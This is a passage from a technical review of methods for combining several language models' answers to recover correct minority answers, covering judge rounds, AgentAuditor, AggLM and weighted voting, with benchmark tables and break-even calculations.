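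3. **Let each model judge.** Each of the three reads the rewritten traces and picks an answer. If they all pick the same one, return it.
4. **Put each choice at a disadvantage.** For each judge, find the rival answer that had the most support originally, and add a second trace for it. If there is no other trace to add, reverse the order of the answers. Then ask the judge again.
5. **Combine the results.** Return an answer if at least one judge picked it both times and more than half the judges picked it the second time. If no answer qualifies, return the majority's choice from the first round or, failing that, the answer with the most votes over both rounds.

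Suppose the judges first pick 15, 12 and 15. The first judge then sees two traces for 12 and stays with 15. The second sees two for 15 and switches to 15. The third sees two for 12 and switches to 12. The second round is 15, 15 and 12. The procedure returns 15 because the first judge kept it after seeing two traces for 12, and two of the three judges chose it in the end. The nine original answers don't count as votes in this decision, but their vote count still has some influence because it decides which four answers the judges see and in what order.

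The table compares several methods with a majority vote on the same 220 competition problems. "Verifier voting" has the three models approve or reject each answer separately and returns the answer with the most approvals.

| Method | Recovery rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' procedure | 53.6% | 98.4% |
| Verifier voting | 40.0% | 89.1% |
| Trusting the model that repeats its own answer most consistently | 11.2% | 96.4% |
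| Voting among nine answers from the strongest model, chosen with hindsight | 46.4% | 94.3% |

Based on these rates, the procedure lost roughly 8% of the available correct answers, compared with 14% for the majority vote. Verifier voting recovered 40% of the correct answers that the majority missed, but it overturned so many correct majority answers that it still lost about 18% overall.

The rewriting and the second round of judging both improved accuracy. On problems that the first step didn't settle, accuracy was 63.4% with the rewriting and 61.3% without it. On problems where the judges disagreed, accuracy was 41.6% with the full second round and 37.6% with no second round. Asking the judges again with the same prompt gave 39.2%, so about two-fifths of the second round's benefit came from repetition alone.

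Rewriting a trace in plain prose removes its style but leaves its false claims, which a judge can still accept if it doesn't recognize them as false. One problem asked how many ways a 20 × 24 rectangle can be divided into 4 × 5 rectangles. The correct trace split the longer side into lengths of 4 and 5 and counted six arrangements. A rival trace answered 1, based on a "standard" argument that every such tiling must be a regular grid. There is no such theorem, but the claim remained in the plain-prose version.

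The extra judging uses fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) than one more answer from each model would. The procedure used 167,000 to 239,000 tokens per problem, depending on the models. A vote among four answers from each model used 183,000 to 273,000 and was 3 to 6 points less accurate. If a vote's token use is proportional to the number of answers, the judging adds about 17% to 21% to the tokens used for the three answers per model that the procedure starts from.

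The procedure can also help recover correct answers that proposers drop during a debate. Accuracy improved when Lee and colleagues applied it to the whole history of a debate, including the answers the models gave before reading each other's work. All of this evidence comes from mathematics problems and models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The procedure also relies on recognising when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but much harder for essays.

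### Auditing the point where traces diverge

Judges in that procedure read whole traces, and a single bad step can be hard to find in several pages of working. AgentAuditor, which Yang and colleagues tested against a plain judge and a re-solver, examines only the points where the traces diverge.

The system first splits each trace into short steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, forming a tree in which traces share a path until they disagree. At each branching point, a model called the auditor reads the last shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It picks a branch by checking the arithmetic, the logic, the conditions of the problem and any assumptions. The system follows that branch to the next split and repeats the process until it reaches an answer. It can keep more than one branch open so that one early mistake by the auditor doesn't determine the answer.

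In one of the paper's examples, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, and the question is how many pizzas to buy. One trace added the cheese and pepperoni slices together, although the two pizzas have different numbers of slices. Another counted the host as a seventh eater. The correct trace calculated the two kinds separately and got 36/12 + 24/8 = 6. A vote lost that answer, but each error was easy to spot at the step where the trace first diverged.

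The auditor also sees how many agents support each branch, which could lead it to follow the majority. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues take questions with known answers, find splits where one branch leads to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and train the auditor to prefer the right branch. The training set includes right branches with both more and less support than the wrong ones, so the number of supporters is a poor guide to which branch to choose. Leaving the support counts out of the prompt would be a simpler way to remove this cue.

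On the GSM8K questions where only a minority of agents were right, the auditor found the correct answer 65.35% of the time, nearly twice as often as the re-solver and about ten times as often as the plain judge. It kept 97.28% of the correct majority answers. On AMC it recovered 81.82% of the correct minority answers, but that is probably 9 of 11 cases, only one more than the plain judge recovered.

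The factual benchmarks provide a better test. The following counts, like the earlier ones for the plain judge, are reconstructed from rounded percentages:

| Benchmark and aggregator | Correct answers recovered that the vote missed | Correct majority answers lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, plain judge | 147 | 131 | +16 |
| MuSiQue, untrained auditor | 124 | 63 | +61 |
| MuSiQue, trained auditor | 186 | 80 | +106 |
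| TriviaQA, plain judge | 152 | 192 | −40 |
| TriviaQA, untrained auditor | 105 | 73 | +32 |
| TriviaQA, trained auditor | 137 | 32 | +105 |

On TriviaQA, the plain judge recovered more correct minority answers than the trained auditor (53.0% of those available, against 47.7%) but still scored lower than a simple vote. The auditor did better there because it kept correct majority answers. Even without training, the tree roughly halved the number of correct majority answers lost on MuSiQue and more than halved it on TriviaQA, but it also recovered fewer minority answers.

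The auditor reads only excerpts, so it used an average of 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the plain judge and 2,046 for the re-solver. The trained version also needs questions with known answers and a training run. Its advantage over voting was smaller with stronger proposers. On GSM8K, it beat voting by 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, where voting was already right at least 92% of the time.

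### Training the aggregator to combine answers

Yang and colleagues train a model to choose between branches. Zhao and colleagues had earlier trained a model, AggLM, to read several solutions and write a final one. AggLM started as Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, which also wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The researchers divided each problem's solutions into sets of eight. AggLM read a set and wrote an answer, which earned a reward of 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't. Training then made the kinds of output that earned rewards more likely.

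The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise. They always used all the hard sets and varied how many easy ones they added. The scores below are averages over four competition benchmarks (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025):

| Easy sets for every 100 hard ones | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training at all | 41.5% |
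| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (every easy set) | 43.0% |

Training on only hard sets had almost no benefit. Zhao and colleagues point out that rewards are rare in this case because many hard sets contain no correct solution. Hard sets also never contain a correct majority, so the aggregator cannot learn when to keep one. If training includes every easy set, the aggregator can get most of its rewards by copying the most common answer. Adding just five easy sets for every hundred hard ones gave most of the benefit.

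The final version used 50 easy sets for every 100 hard ones. On AIME 2025, it scored 50.0%, compared with 45.9% for a majority vote and 44.9% for the same model without training. On HMMT 2025, it scored 32.1%, compared with 26.7% for the vote and 27.9% for the untrained model. Its advantage over voting was largest when the solutions were widely split, and it did about as well as voting when most of them agreed. These benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

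AggLM still lost many correct answers. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 61.4% of AIME 2025 problems and 44.3% of HMMT 2025 problems, so AggLM must have lost the correct answer on at least 19% and 28% of those problems, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because AggLM can also solve problems that all eight solutions got wrong.

AggLM's training transferred to solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. With these, it beat voting by 8.4 points on HMMT 2024 and 4.3 on HMMT 2025, but by only about one point on each AIME. AggLM wrote only 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per problem, about a third as many as a single solution needed. On three of the four benchmarks, it did better with eight solutions than voting did with sixteen.

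Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it can't teach the aggregator to give sound reasons. One problem asks how many sums in a given range can be made with the fewest 1-, 10- and 25-cent coins by always taking the largest coin that fits. AggLM chose the correct answer, 610, but gave a false explanation of why the method sometimes fails. It wrote that the amount left after the 25-cent coins could be made with fewer 10- and 1-cent coins. For 30 cents, the method takes a 25-cent coin and leaves five cents, which always takes five 1-cent coins. Using fewer coins requires replacing the 25-cent coin as well, to make 30 cents from three 10-cent coins. A user who checked the explanation might reject a correct answer.

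Training may not always help this much. Zhao and colleagues mention that another group trained a similar aggregator at about the same time and reported modest gains. They suggest that the base model and the mix of examples may explain this.

### Giving some votes more weight

All the methods so far except routing need a program, a trace or an explanation to examine. When the proposers return only a letter or a date, the system can still improve how it counts their votes.

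Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for models of unequal accuracy. For a question with K options, each model's vote should count

**weight = ln[accuracy × (K − 1) / (1 − accuracy)]**

The expression in brackets is how many times as likely the model is to give the right answer as any particular wrong one, the ratio used to calculate the earlier odds of 9.3 to 1. Because of the logarithm, adding up votes has the same effect as multiplying these ratios.

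Suppose two models with 60% accuracy choose A and a third chooses B. Each vote for A has a weight of ln 6, or 1.79, so A gets 3.58. If the third model is 90% accurate, its vote has a weight of ln 36, also 3.58, so A and B tie. At 92%, the weight is 3.83 and B wins. The third model's answer would then win every time, so weighted voting would amount to sending every question to that model. If all three models are equally accurate, their votes have equal weight, as in ordinary majority voting.

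Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the answers alone does better when the models' errors are independent given the correct answer. Real models share too many mistakes to meet that condition, but the rule still gives each of their votes full weight.

Estimating models' accuracies normally requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues also offer methods that need only the models' answers to many questions, and use how often each pair of models agrees. Suppose three models answer yes/no questions and their errors are independent. If the first two agree on 68% of questions, and each agrees with the third on 62%, the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 80%, 80% and 70%. But this simple calculation fails when a correct minority answer needs protection. If two models agree because they share a mistake, the calculation overestimates their accuracy and gives their votes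 more weight.

One of these methods, Inverse Surprising Popularity, uses the correlations directly instead of first estimating accuracies. Ai and colleagues prove that it has an advantage over majority voting under their assumptions, and they extend their theory to models whose errors are related. They report that their methods beat majority voting on general-knowledge questions, comparisons of model replies, and data from a maternal health programme.

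A vote can go wrong by counting equal answers separately because they are written differently. If two proposers write 1/2 and 0.5 and two others both write 2, a program that compares text finds that only 2 appears twice and returns it. On 750 sets of answers to hard MATH problems, Hu grouped mathematically equal answers before choosing the largest group. This corrected 39 wrong majority answers and made 4 correct ones wrong, a gain of 4.67 points without an aggregator. Both language models that read the same solutions had done worse than the ordinary vote.

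### When rescuing minority answers stops paying

The methods differ most in what a team must have before it can use them:

| Method | Are known answers needed? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | No | Tests that come with the task |
| Generated tests | No | Code that a computer can run |
| Switch to routing | Yes, for the bank of past questions | Graded answers from every model in the system |
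| Each answer shown once, then a second round | No | Reasoning traces, and final answers that a program can match |
| AgentAuditor | Only to train the auditor | Traces with visible steps |
| AggLM | Yes, for training | Training answers that a program can check |
| Weights from accuracy | Yes, unless the models' accuracies are already known | A fixed set of answer options |
| Weights from agreement | No | The same models' answers to many questions |

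A team also has to know whether the method helps more than it harms. By the gain identity, a method that returns one of the proposed answers breaks even with the majority vote when

**harm rate = (share of recoverable questions × recovery rate) / share of questions the majority got right**

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, a correct answer was available on 83.6% of problems and the majority was right on 72.2%, which leaves 11.4% recoverable. For a recovery rate of 53.6%, the limit is

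**(11.4% × 53.6%) / 72.2% ≈ 8.5%**

| Method | Harm rate | Harm rate at which it breaks even | Approximate gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' procedure | 1.6% | 8.5% | +5.0 points |
| Verifier voting | 10.9% | 6.3% | −3.3 points |
| Trusting the most consistent model | 3.6% | 1.8% | −1.3 points |

Verifier voting recovered two-fifths of the recoverable answers but still made the system worse. Even if it had recovered all of them, a harm rate of 15.8% would have cancelled the benefit. The procedure by Lee and colleagues has a harm rate of 1.6%, well below the level that would cancel its benefit. However, that rate is based on only about two or three of the problems that the majority got right for each group of models.

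A team needs some questions with known answers to calculate its own limit, even if the method itself needs none. The limit also falls as the proposers improve. If better models raised the majority's accuracy to 90% and the share of questions with an available correct answer to 94%, only 4% of questions would be recoverable. A method that recovers 53.6% of those would break even at a harm rate of 2.4%. At the 1.6% harm rate that Lee and colleagues measured, it would gain 0.7 percentage points, for roughly the same extra cost per question.
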